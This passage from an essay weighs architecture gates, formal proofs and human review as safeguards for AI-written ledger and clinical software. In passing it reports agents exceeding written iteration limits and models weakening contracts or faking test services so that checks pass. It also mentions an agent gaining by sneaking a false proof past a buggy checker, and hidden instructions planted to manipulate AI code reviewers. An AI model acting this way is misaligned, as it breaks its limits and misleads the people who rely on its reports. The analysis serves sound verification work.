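The project first tried the simpler method of describing the rules to agents and trusting them to comply. It used prompts and sample code but no gates, and agents kept breaking the same kinds of rule. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports a similar result for limits on how long agents may work. Agents that had only a written limit of 30 iterations often exceeded it, with one reaching 67, while agents whose limit was built into the surrounding software never did.

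*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) is the largest study of how structural demands affect agents. The agents were asked to build the server side of a small publishing site with articles, comments and user profiles. The researchers kept the site's 19 operations the same and varied the number of demands on how to build it.

At the lowest level, the agent only had to use a particular web framework, a toolkit for handling requests from browsers. The researchers then added up to three more requirements: a fixed four-layer structure, a particular database, and a particular library for working with that database. Eight frameworks and ten combinations of requirements gave 80 tasks. The researchers tested each program with 291 assertions, or individual checks on its responses, and scored it zero if it broke a structural requirement.

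Eight pairings of a model with an agent program passed more than half of the assertions at the lowest level. With all three demands added, their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points. The best pairing still passed 78.6% of assertions, but only 8.3% of its programs passed all of them. The second figure matters more for a ledger, because a program that posts only four-fifths of its entries correctly is unusable.

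The choice of database lowered the pass rate most, by 19.3 points for one database and 14.3 for the other. The four-layer structure lowered it by 9.1 points, and the library by less than two. Dente and colleagues also gave agents 20 tasks that involved restoring missing features to one of five existing codebases, and the best pairing completed 55% of them.

Chen and Cheng cite this study as evidence that agents comply less well as constraints accumulate, but it is at least as strong an argument for good behavioural tests. When the researchers ignored the structural checks and counted only behaviour, no score changed by more than 2.7 points. Most of the failing programs had the required structure but did the wrong thing, for example by running a database query that returned the wrong results. Simple structural checks would have passed many of them.

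The study also suggests a drawback of the method. Chen and Cheng chose an architecture with many rules, which gives the gates more to check. If such rules also make agents more likely to get the behaviour wrong, the rules may have helped cause some of the errors that the gates and tests catch. A team should therefore have a reason beyond taste for each rule.

Dente and colleagues presented the work in October 2026, but the results date from May or earlier, and current models are considerably stronger. Canedo's *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect a smaller effect now. Canedo had six models build the same system from descriptions in five formats, ranging from plain prose to precise code interfaces. The choice of format changed the average quality score by 0.17 and 0.92 points on a ten-point scale for the two strongest models, and by 0.83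 to 2.42 points for the four weaker ones.

This suggests that strong models need less help to follow a design, although Canedo did not test what happens as demands accumulate. He also cites CodeSpec, a system in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when they could run the specification as a check and 43.8% when they could only read it. Better models may therefore need fewer written explanations but still benefit from checks they can run.

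### How far one project can take the argument

All of Chen and Cheng's evidence comes from one Scrum-management system with one architecture and no financial or clinical functions. The builders were all Claude models, so the results may not carry over to other model families. Some supporting libraries are public, but the system, its specifications and its gates are not, so outsiders cannot check how demanding the gates are. Chen also founded a company that sells training and consulting in AI-assisted development and in parts of this architecture. That does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat them.

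The project also had no comparison group. The team did not have the same agents build the system without gates under otherwise equal conditions, or have people review the code in the usual way. The project shows that the method can work for an experienced and committed team, but not how much safer the result was than the alternatives.

For banks and hospitals, the project's most serious gap is that one person was the Scrum expert, the main author of the rules, and the judge of whether the specification fit the real world. In a bank, an accountant may know the rule while an analyst writes it down and an engineer designs the gates. The project could not test for misunderstandings between these people, which are a likely source of wrong specifications. Chen and Cheng also propose regular reviews in which people judge whether a system still serves its users, but they have not yet set any up.

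With this method, a pharmacist or auditor who had no part in the project could review the scenarios, requirements and rules of behaviour without reading the program. They would also need to try the finished system. In one of Moreira's 12 projects, the person in charge approved the work without running it, and four defects were found afterwards.

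## The case for mathematical proof in place of code review

Chen and Cheng's gates check the form of a program, and their tests run it on chosen inputs. Advocates of formal verification want a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every possible input. A computer checks the proof, so people need to read only the specification, whether a careful engineer or an unreliable model wrote the code.

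The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He imagines programmers no longer looking at AI-written code, just as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. If the model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that proof gives a guarantee rather than just the confidence that comes from testing, and that a model cannot get around this guarantee by fitting its code to the tests. He also wants the checker to come from someone other than the company that supplies the AI, since a company that provided both would have a conflict of interest. This is sensible, although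 de Moura himself has an interest in Lean's success.

### What a proof checker does

Each function gets a contract made up of preconditions, which must be true when another part of the program calls the function, and postconditions, which must be true when the function finishes. The program may also have invariants, such as a rule that no balance is ever negative.

A verifier cannot try every possible number of rounds of a loop, so the programmer or agent supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every round. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its invariant is that after i rounds the total is i(i + 1)/2.

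If a loop adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, the total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when i and the total are both zero. If it is true after i rounds, the next round adds i + 1, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it is still true. The loop stops when i reaches n, so the final total must be n(n + 1)/2, whatever n is.

Tools check this kind of reasoning in two main ways. Dafny (a language designed for verification), Verus (an extension of the language Rust) and Frama-C (a tool for C programs) turn the code and its contract into a list of logical conditions and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. If the solver cannot prove a condition, the tool reports where the proof failed. In Lean, a person or an AI constructs the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. De Moura prefers Lean's approach partly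 because solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes.

A failed proof does not always mean the code is wrong. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) shows three versions of a function that finds the first place a value appears in a list. One version searched correctly, but the solver ran out of time because of how the code stepped through memory. Another lacked a necessary loop invariant. The third did the same job in a form the solver could handle, and passed all 24 conditions.

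### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a bank wants a function that moves money from one account to another, with balances in whole cents. A contract might look like this, where "old" marks a value from before the transfer:

```
Transfer(from, to, amount)
  requires  from ≠ to
  requires  0 < amount ≤ balance[from]
  ensures   balance[from] = old balance[from] − amount
  ensures   balance[to]   = old balance[to] + amount
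  ensures   every other balance is unchanged
```

An agent writes two lines of code to meet it:

```
balance[from] := balance[from] − amount
balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
```

The paying account starts with a, the receiving account starts with b, and the amount transferred is x. The first line leaves a − x in the paying account. The second leaves b + x in the receiving account and does not change the paying account, because they are different accounts. The code changes nothing else, so all three postconditions hold.

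A transfer of x from an account holding a to one holding b cannot take the paying account below zero, because x is at most a. It also neither creates nor destroys money, because (a − x) + (b + x) = a + b. This reasoning doesn't depend on particular numbers, so it applies to every pair of different accounts and every permitted amount. If transfers are the only operations that change balances, both facts still hold after a million transfers.

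The proof also covers cases that a tester might forget. Suppose the agent had written code that reads both balances and then writes both new ones. If a customer transferred $100 from an account to itself, the second write would replace the first and the account would gain $100. The first precondition prevents this by requiring the two accounts to differ, and the verifier accepts a call to the function only if this can be proved. If someone deletes that precondition, the proof fails.

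A function that did nothing would satisfy a weaker contract that required only that the total stay the same and no balance become negative. Even the full contract allows a transfer to the wrong customer, because it accepts any two different accounts.

### How well AI writes proofs

In *VeriStruct*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested their system on eleven Rust data-structure modules, including a ring buffer (a fixed-size queue that reuses its space). The system had to add contracts, invariants and proof hints in Verus without changing the code. It fully verified ten of the modules, and 128 of the 129 functions overall.

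A model that writes its own contracts can make them trivially easy to meet. To prevent this, the team also required the verifier to prove the assertions in a set of unit tests, which it could not do from empty contracts. This is a good safeguard, but it depends on the tests, which the team also wrote with a model's help.

More recent systems write the code as well as the proof. They send the verifier's error messages back to the model, which tries again. The table compares these systems with a single attempt by a model.

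| Study | Problems | What the AI had to write | Single attempt | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues | 782 Dafny programs (DafnyBench) | Missing proof hints | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues | 250 competition problems in Dafny | Code and proof | 11.6% | 56.4% |
| Wang and Sun | HumanEval-X, in C | Code, contract and proof | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| Wang and Sun | FM-Bench, in C | Code, contract and proof | 44.3% | 80.0% |
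| Wang and Sun | LiveCodeBench Lite, in C | Code, contract and proof | 6.5% | 58.7% |

Wang and Sun counted a program as a success only if it also passed an automated check that its contract kept the substance of the original request. Breen and colleagues' system succeeded only 28% of the time on the hardest fifth of the competition problems.

The team also ran the 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems. None gave a wrong answer in the tests, as advocates of proof would hope. But 89 took too long or used too much memory, partly because the team had translated them into Python, a slower language, and partly because the contracts set no limits on time or memory. A bedside alarm proved correct under a similar contract could still sound too late.

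Results also depend heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best single model solved 76.4% of Dafny tasks and 30.7% of Verus tasks. On a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks, the best model solved 38.0%. These figures are more than a year old, and models have improved quickly. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best DafnyBench score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% on re-evaluation, and Breen and colleagues have since exceeded that score.

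AI models are still much worse at writing complete verified programs than at filling in missing proof hints. On 687 problems from VeriContest, a 2026 Rust benchmark, GPT-5.5 had the best published end-to-end score, 5.51%. A system of seven agents reached 7.79% in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). Current models are stronger than those in these studies, so the scores probably understate what is now possible.

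### How far the cost has fallen

Cost used to be the main objection to proof. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. As of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of a specialist's work for each line of code. Few banks would have paid for that much work on software whose rules change every year.

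In 2026, AI agents finished much larger proofs within weeks. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Mathematicians had expected a computer-checked proof to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean with only occasional instructions from one researcher.

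The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, but in 34 places they had to depart notably from the published proof. Experts had written and read those arguments, which is evidence that a proof checker finds errors that human readers miss.

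Agents have done similar work on software. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

The objection that specialists would take years to write a proof is therefore no longer convincing. But the mathematicians already knew what they wanted to prove. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. A bank with a new rule for overdraft fees has no trusted formal statement to compare with, so someone must write one.

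### Contracts that prove too little

Vempaty and colleagues show that "verified" can mean very little. They reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code for small programming problems. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked matters such as whether these programs would finish, but not whether their answers were right in general. The sample prompt had no postconditions either, so the model was following its example. A buyer who saw only the 99.1% figure would be badly misled about how much had been proved.

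In the team's own system, every program had to prove a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on another. The most likely explanation is that the specifications were incomplete, though the tests do not establish the cause of each failure. The paper's example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only an answer of zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

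Some safeguards stop an agent from weakening a contract to make its job easier. Breen and colleagues' system rejects a program if any clause of the original contract is missing or if the agent has told Dafny to assume something without proof. A second model checks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. These safeguards preserve the original contract but do not improve it if it was poor to begin with.

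Vempaty and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the contract rejects wrong answers. This could work well in a hospital. A pharmacist could list doses that the software must never produce for particular patients, and engineers could confirm that the contract rejects every one. For the transfer function, the list should include a transfer that moves no money.

### Checking that a formal statement means what people intended

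A strict contract can also be wrong. If it contains the wrong maximum dose, the agent will prove that the software enforces that wrong maximum.

Trying to prove a formal statement exposes some mistakes in it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but allow the numbers to be zero. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it. But a statement that is too weak, or that accurately describes the wrong rule, can still be proved, so the attempt doesn't expose the mistake.

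AI can help check whether a translation into formal language keeps the original meaning, but not yet reliably. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a system that translates mathematics problems into Lean and uses a language model to judge whether each translation kept its meaning. They tested the model on 45 deliberately difficult translations, 25 of which Lean accepted despite subtle errors such as a wrong index in a sum. The model agreed with the majority of three people proficient in Lean on 32 of the 45 (71.1%).

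The judge did better on two larger public collections, agreeing with the reference labels 85.7% and 88.8% of the time. Of the translations it approved, 12% were wrong in one collection and about 18% in the other, and this error rate matters more to a bank or hospital than overall agreement. The judge was a fairly small open model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. But competition mathematics is worded much more precisely than most accounting policies or treatment guidelines.

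People make these mistakes too. Hirtz and colleagues compared their system's output with human-written Lean versions of 91 Olympiad problems and found that eight of the human versions were defective or unfinished. One problem requires finding two groups of numbers that have the same sum and no members in common. The human version did not require the groups to contain any numbers, so two empty groups satisfied it. A contract has the same kind of error if a transfer that does nothing can satisfy it.

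Reading "only the specification" can also be a lot of work. The statement Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them, and he considers the successful proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. Anyone told that a ledger is verified should therefore ask exactly what has been proved about it.

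Kleppmann and de Moura both accept that the specification becomes the hard part. De Moura suggests that AI could explain formal specifications in plain language to people who cannot read them. Kleppmann thinks subtleties may get lost in translation but calls the risk manageable. I am less confident that it is manageable for a dosing rule.

 A pharmacist who read only the explanation would be approving the explanation, and the contract behind it might have lost a condition.

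### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. The proof of the transfer assumes that nothing happens between the two lines of code. If the computer crashes after the first line, the money has left one account but not reached the other. If two transfers run at once, both may start from the same balance, and one may overwrite the other's result.

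Engineers can include crashes and simultaneous transfers in the mathematical model and prove that the software handles them. De Moura cites Veil, a tool built on Lean that has been used to verify protocols that let any number of computers agree on a result. But a proof about a dose calculator cannot establish that a nurse entered the patient's weight correctly.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that shows both the value and the limits of proof. A Claude agent attacked the verified zlib code with fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a tiny malicious file could crash the part that opens archives, but nobody had proved anything about that part. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program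 relies on.

The runtime, the compiler and the proof checker are all part of the trusted base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the proof to mean anything. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026), a security site, reports that Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda both accepted it. The disproof exploited a bug that, according to Lean's release notes (2026), let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including a false one.

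Lean's developers released a fix three days after the disproof appeared, but de Moura said of the July bug, "This is going to keep happening." In September they fixed three more such bugs, which they had found by having AI attack Lean's kernel. Kleppmann had written that it was virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. That is still fair for honest mistakes, but it looks too optimistic for an agent that gains by getting its proof accepted.

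Using several proof checkers helps because any disagreement between them reveals a bug. A talk by the Lean team (2026) lists independent kernels written in different programming languages. However, Nanoda, another checker, did not have the same bug as Lean's kernel, so the false disproof must have exploited a different weakness in each. A supplier that wanted to replace code review with proof would need evidence that its checkers could be trusted.

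### Where proof fits in ledgers and clinical systems

Proof is most useful where people can state a rule exactly and agree on it. Most ledgers and clinical systems contain some rules like this alongside questions that need judgement.

| Part of the system | What a proof can establish | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Debits equal credits, and no payment posts twice | Whether the entry is in the right account |
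| Instalments | Rounded instalments add up to the full debt | Whether the contract with the customer allows the charge |
| Dose calculation | Units convert correctly, and no dose exceeds the stated maximum | Whether the maximum is right for these patients |
| Access to records | Only people with a stated role can change a prescription | Which roles should have that power |

The best deployed examples concern access. De Moura reports that Amazon's cloud division verified Cedar, its engine for deciding who may do what, and that Microsoft is using Lean to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. The guarantee for Cedar is indirect, however. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) explains that Cedar's Lean model is separate from the hand-written program that customers use, and that engineers rely on tests to show that the two agree.

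Iammongkol and colleagues avoid this gap by generating the C code directly from a 245-line specification. A single proof covers every policy their restricted language can express, so administrators can edit the rules without a new proof. The language could express the complete access list of OPNsense, a real firewall. The proof assumes that the compiler works and that the login system has assigned each user the right role. It shows that the software enforces the policy as written, but doesn't show whether the policy is good.

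This approach would suit a hospital's rules about who may change a prescription, which are fairly simple and rarely need complicated calculations. Engineers have less experience applying it to the rest of a clinical system or to ledgers. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that formal methods were still uncommon in industry, even among medical device engineers.

De Moura suggests a shortcut that could make specifications easier for accountants and pharmacists to check. People write a simple program that may be slow but is obviously correct. An AI then writes a faster version and proves that the two always give the same results. A pharmacist could probably follow a short dose calculation more easily than a page of logical formulas. A bank could likewise use its old ledger software as the reference for an AI-written replacement, but the replacement would then provably reproduce the old software's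 mistakes.

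## The case for an independent human verifier, and how well people do the job

If a bank's new ledger provably reproduces the mistakes of its old one, someone still has to notice them. Defenders of independent human verification want a competent person from outside the project to look for such mistakes before release. Only some of their four reasons require a human. The others require only a checker that is truly separate from the author, which could in principle be a machine.

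### Why a separate person

Some rules never reach the specification, because the people who use them every day take them for granted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a test in which Claude reviewed short functions that each contained one planted bug. It caught textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. It missed the bug in a function that estimated an interest rate between known rates with a method that broke an unstated convention. In all five reviews of that function, Claude flagged that the input might not be sorted, then passed the function as correct.

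Such conventions can matter a great deal. Suppose a bank knows that the one-year rate is 4% and the two-year rate is 5%, both continuously compounded, and needs a rate for 18 months. Averaging the two rates gives 4.5%. Another common method averages the total interest over each period. The totals are 4% × 1 = 4% and 5% × 2 = 10%, so the total for 18 months is 7%, or about 4.67% a year. The two methods differ by about $230,000 in the present value of $100 million due in 18 months. Both methods are reasonable, and the code doesn't show which one the bank has agreed to use.

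A programmer who had never worked with interest rates would probably have approved the function too. This reason therefore calls for a finance or health practitioner, who may or may not be able to read code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, 158 of whom said AI-written changes were harder to approve than human ones. Of those 158, 40.5% mentioned missing project context or domain rules, the most common difficulty. But an automated check can often enforce a rule once a practitioner in the field has written it down.

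Authors also tend to repeat their misunderstandings in their own tests. The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* describes an agent that invented external services and then wrote imitations of them for its tests, so the tests matched the code even though the services did not exist. Practitioners in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried about this kind of error when AI both writes and reviews the code.

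A checker must be independent to catch such errors, but it does not have to be human. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the same flaws in review that it tends to write, and proposes using several different models. Human checkers can lose their independence too. A pharmacist who reads the agent's explanation of a dose before calculating the dose may adopt the agent's mistake, so the pharmacist should first calculate it from the hospital's own protocol.

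Someone must also be answerable for the result, though that person does not have to do the checking. An employer can dismiss a person, and a professional body can withdraw a pharmacist's licence, but neither sanction works on a model. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents would pause their review of an AI-written change if its ownership was unclear, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

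Finally, a separate person makes fraud and tampering harder. A developer who can write, approve and release a change alone can divert a few cents from every payment. If someone else must approve the change, the developer has to deceive or recruit that person, which is why auditors look for separated duties. An automated gate that developers cannot alter gives some of the same protection, but whoever administers it could misuse that power. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in code to manipulate an AI reviewer. A human reviewer would not obey those instructions but could be deceived in other ways.

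| Reason for a separate verifier | Does it need a human? | Does it need independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Some rules are unwritten | Yes, someone who does the work | Not always, since a practitioner on the project may know the rule |
| Authors repeat their mistakes in their tests | No | Yes, from the author's reasoning |
| Someone must be answerable | Yes, directly or through a company | No |
| Fraud and tampering | Partly, since people control the machines | Yes, from the author's control |

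One code reviewer from the same team addresses few of these concerns. A hospital would do better to have a pharmacist check the dosing rules, a separate team or system derive the tests, and someone outside the project control the release.

### What earlier studies found

Engineers have inspected code systematically for half a century. In the classic method, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976, several inspectors with assigned roles study the code in advance and then go through it together in a meeting. Modern code review is lighter. A colleague reads the changed lines in a web tool, leaves comments and approves the change or asks for corrections.

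Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* (2004) compiles detection rates from earlier research. Formal inspections typically found 45–70% of the defects present and informal reviews found 20–35%, so even a good inspection missed many. Most teams now use a lighter form of review that resembles the informal kind. Controlled experiments have also found that reviewers are more effective on smaller changes.

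Research cited in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) found that software components had fewer fixes after release when people had reviewed a high proportion of the changes. This gives some support to human review, but careful teams may both review more and write better code, so the research does not show how much of the difference came from review.

These rates also cover all defects, whereas a reviewer at the end of an automated pipeline sees only those the gates missed. If a change contains 100 defects and the gates stop 95, a reviewer who finds 60% of the rest will remove three and leave two. But if the reviewer mostly notices the kinds of error the gates already catch, all five may remain. A reviewer's overall detection rate is therefore less important than whether they look for errors the gates can't find.

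### How people review AI-written code

Recent studies mostly measure attention, trust and approval rather than the share of defects that reviewers find, but they give good reason to doubt that people will read AI-written code more carefully than code written by other people.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. The same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could isolate the label's effect.

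Participants spent up to 60% longer on a passage when it carried the label. For a complicated passage of 25 lines, that meant about 15 extra seconds. But their eyes jumped about as far across the code with the label as without it, and shorter jumps would have indicated more detailed reading. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many each person found, so the extra time may still have helped.

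Code complexity appears to affect reviewers' decisions more than a label identifying the author as human or AI. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but labelling a revision as human or AI had no clear effect. Warning reviewers that AI wrote a change may therefore help them less than simplifying the change.

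Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents in public projects, through 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, first and second halves of each record | 30.1% | 36.8% |
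| Comments on particular lines per review, first and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait between proposal and review, first and second halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Easier changes don't explain this pattern well, since the typical size of agents' changes stayed flat, and neither does general leniency, since approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. The longer wait is probably due to a growing queue rather than slower reading.

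Another analysis of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. It found that more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. Both analyses can be right, because people may now review more of the agents' changes but give each one less attention.

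Much of this review was not independent, however. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' changes, and the comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes appear to get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. For a bank's purposes, the developer should count as the author, because they chose the task and the instructions that may contain the mistake.

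Reviewers at one large technology company still object to AI-written code. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) reports a year-long study of 3.52 million changes there. AI-written C++ code drew 1.39 times as many comments as human-written code and 1.92 times as many blocking objections, which the author must resolve. The company later reverted the AI-written code less often. Reviewers may have removed the worst problems, or the code may have been good to begin with, but either way it took them more effort to check.

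### What engineers believe and admit

Agarwal and colleagues also used engineers' writing on the subject to build a theory of how AI changes review. Their 3,100 documents were blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, so the title does not refer to a survey of 3,100 people. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together.

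Engineers usually say that AI-written code is so plentiful and polished that reviewers skim it and eventually approve it by reflex. The code also often comes without an explanation of its design, and reviewers who do not know what was intended cannot easily judge whether the code achieves it.

Many engineers expect the damage to accumulate, because each skimmed change leaves reviewers less able to judge the next. Others expect AI assistance to make reviewers better by taking over routine checks. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the theory, and their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and vendors. The theory is still useful because its proposed causes are specific enough for a bank to measure in its own teams.

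Engineers' stated intentions are stricter than the behaviour Yu and colleagues observed. Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents to imagine a change with one part that was probably right but that they could not verify in time. If AI had written the change, 43.9% would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% if a human had written it. They would also rely less on tests and more on their own reasoning about critical cases for an AI-written change than for a human-written one. A verifier for a ledger should behave this way, but the survey measured only what people said they would do.

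*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who use AI to write software. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The survey cannot show that one caused the other, but a causal link is plausible.

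Working with an AI assistant may encourage trust in it. Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers paired with an AI assistant accepted suggestions uncritically more often than those paired with another person. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 47-person experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Someone who built software with an agent is therefore a poor choice to verify it.

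Two industry surveys suggest that software teams often don't fully understand AI-written code. *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) comes from TestMu AI, which sells testing tools. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey. Both companies profit from worry about review, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

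### Forms of human checking

Reading every line, the most familiar form of checking, is sometimes practical. At the eye-tracking experiment's limit of ten minutes per 77 lines, one person would need about 52 hours to read the 24,000 lines of production code in Chen and Cheng's system. A bank could do that once for the core of a ledger, but not every time agents rebuilt it.

Reading code is also less effective when the reviewer can't tell which parts need the most care. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on a design study with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, points out that every line a model writes has the same apparent confidence. A reviewer who knows the colleague who wrote the code can guess which parts were difficult and ask about them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, recommends reviewing each part in proportion to its risk. For a ledger,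 the code that moves money and controls access would come first.

A specialist can instead review the specification and the expected values. In the dosing example, a pharmacist working from the hospital's protocol would see at once, without reading any code, that a test expecting 1,100 mg for an 80 kg adult was wrong. The pharmacist should also choose awkward cases, such as patients just above and below 67 kg, where the 1,000 mg maximum begins to apply.

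This form makes the best use of scarce expertise, provided that the specialist works out the answers before seeing the agent's. Reviewers seem willing to check code against a statement of intent. In the eye-tracking experiment, the labels included a prompt, and seven of the 32 participants said they had treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. But if a prompt contained the wrong dose, code with the same error would pass that check.

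Random sampling costs less than reading everything. If a verifier checks a fraction *f* of all changes, and *k* of them are faulty, then

chance that the sample includes at least one faulty change = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including a faulty change if there is only one, and about a 65% chance of including at least one if there are ten. A verifier who recognises only half of the faults would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Sampling therefore gives little protection against a single error, such as one wrong dose, but it can reveal a careless team or a common kind of error. It may also deter fraud, because nobody knows which changes the verifier will choose.

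Domain experts can also try the finished software on realistic cases. An accountant might enter a refund that crosses the end of a tax year, and a nurse might correct a patient's weight after ordering a drug. Experts can find missing steps this way, including ones that no specification mentioned. One engineer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complained, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." The complaint is fair, because trying the software will rarely expose a hidden way to steal money or a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

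| Form of checking | Most likely to find | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every line | Faulty logic, hidden payments and unauthorised access | Unwritten rules, and subtle faults in large changes |
| Reviewing specifications and expected values | Wrong rules, amounts and limits | Faults outside the chosen cases |
| Random sampling | Common faults and careless work | A single serious fault |
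| Experts trying cases | Missing steps and results that look wrong to a practitioner | Rare conditions and deliberate tampering |

For ledgers and clinical software, it makes sense for specialists to check the expected values and try cases, while an independent engineer reads the small part of the code that could do the most harm. Sampling can cover the rest. People then work where automated checks are weakest, and no one has to stay alert through thousands of lines of fluent code.

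### A name on the form

Critics object that a required reviewer often signs off on software without making it safer, then gets blamed for a defect that nobody could have found in the time allowed. The studies of habituation and complex code make this a serious objection. Requiring a reviewer may even make the software less safe, if colleagues check it less carefully because they believe someone else already has.

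The objection holds against nominal review, but not against verification by someone who has the knowledge and time to check the software and the power to reject it. A hospital can test which kind it has by planting known faults in a practice copy of its dosing software, mixing them with ordinary changes and counting how many of the faults the verifier finds. If the verifier misses nine out of ten, the review is nominal, and the hospital should change the job or stop counting it as a safeguard.

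Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having someone else examine long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside later defects. They have not tested these measures, but all three are easy enough to try. Some engineers also argue that review improves when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors know they are responsible for the result. That is plausible for authors who can correct their work, but it will not help a verifier who has too many changes to review before a deadline.

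Blame can also make a verifier too cautious. Someone who is punished for every missed defect but never for delay has good reason to block any change they doubt. The hospital should therefore count the sound changes the verifier rejects as well as the faulty ones they approve, since a rejected change might have corrected a dangerous dose.

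## Costly errors that pass automated checks

One more automated check would often catch an error that the existing gates miss, but someone has to know which check to add.

### A year's fee booked in December

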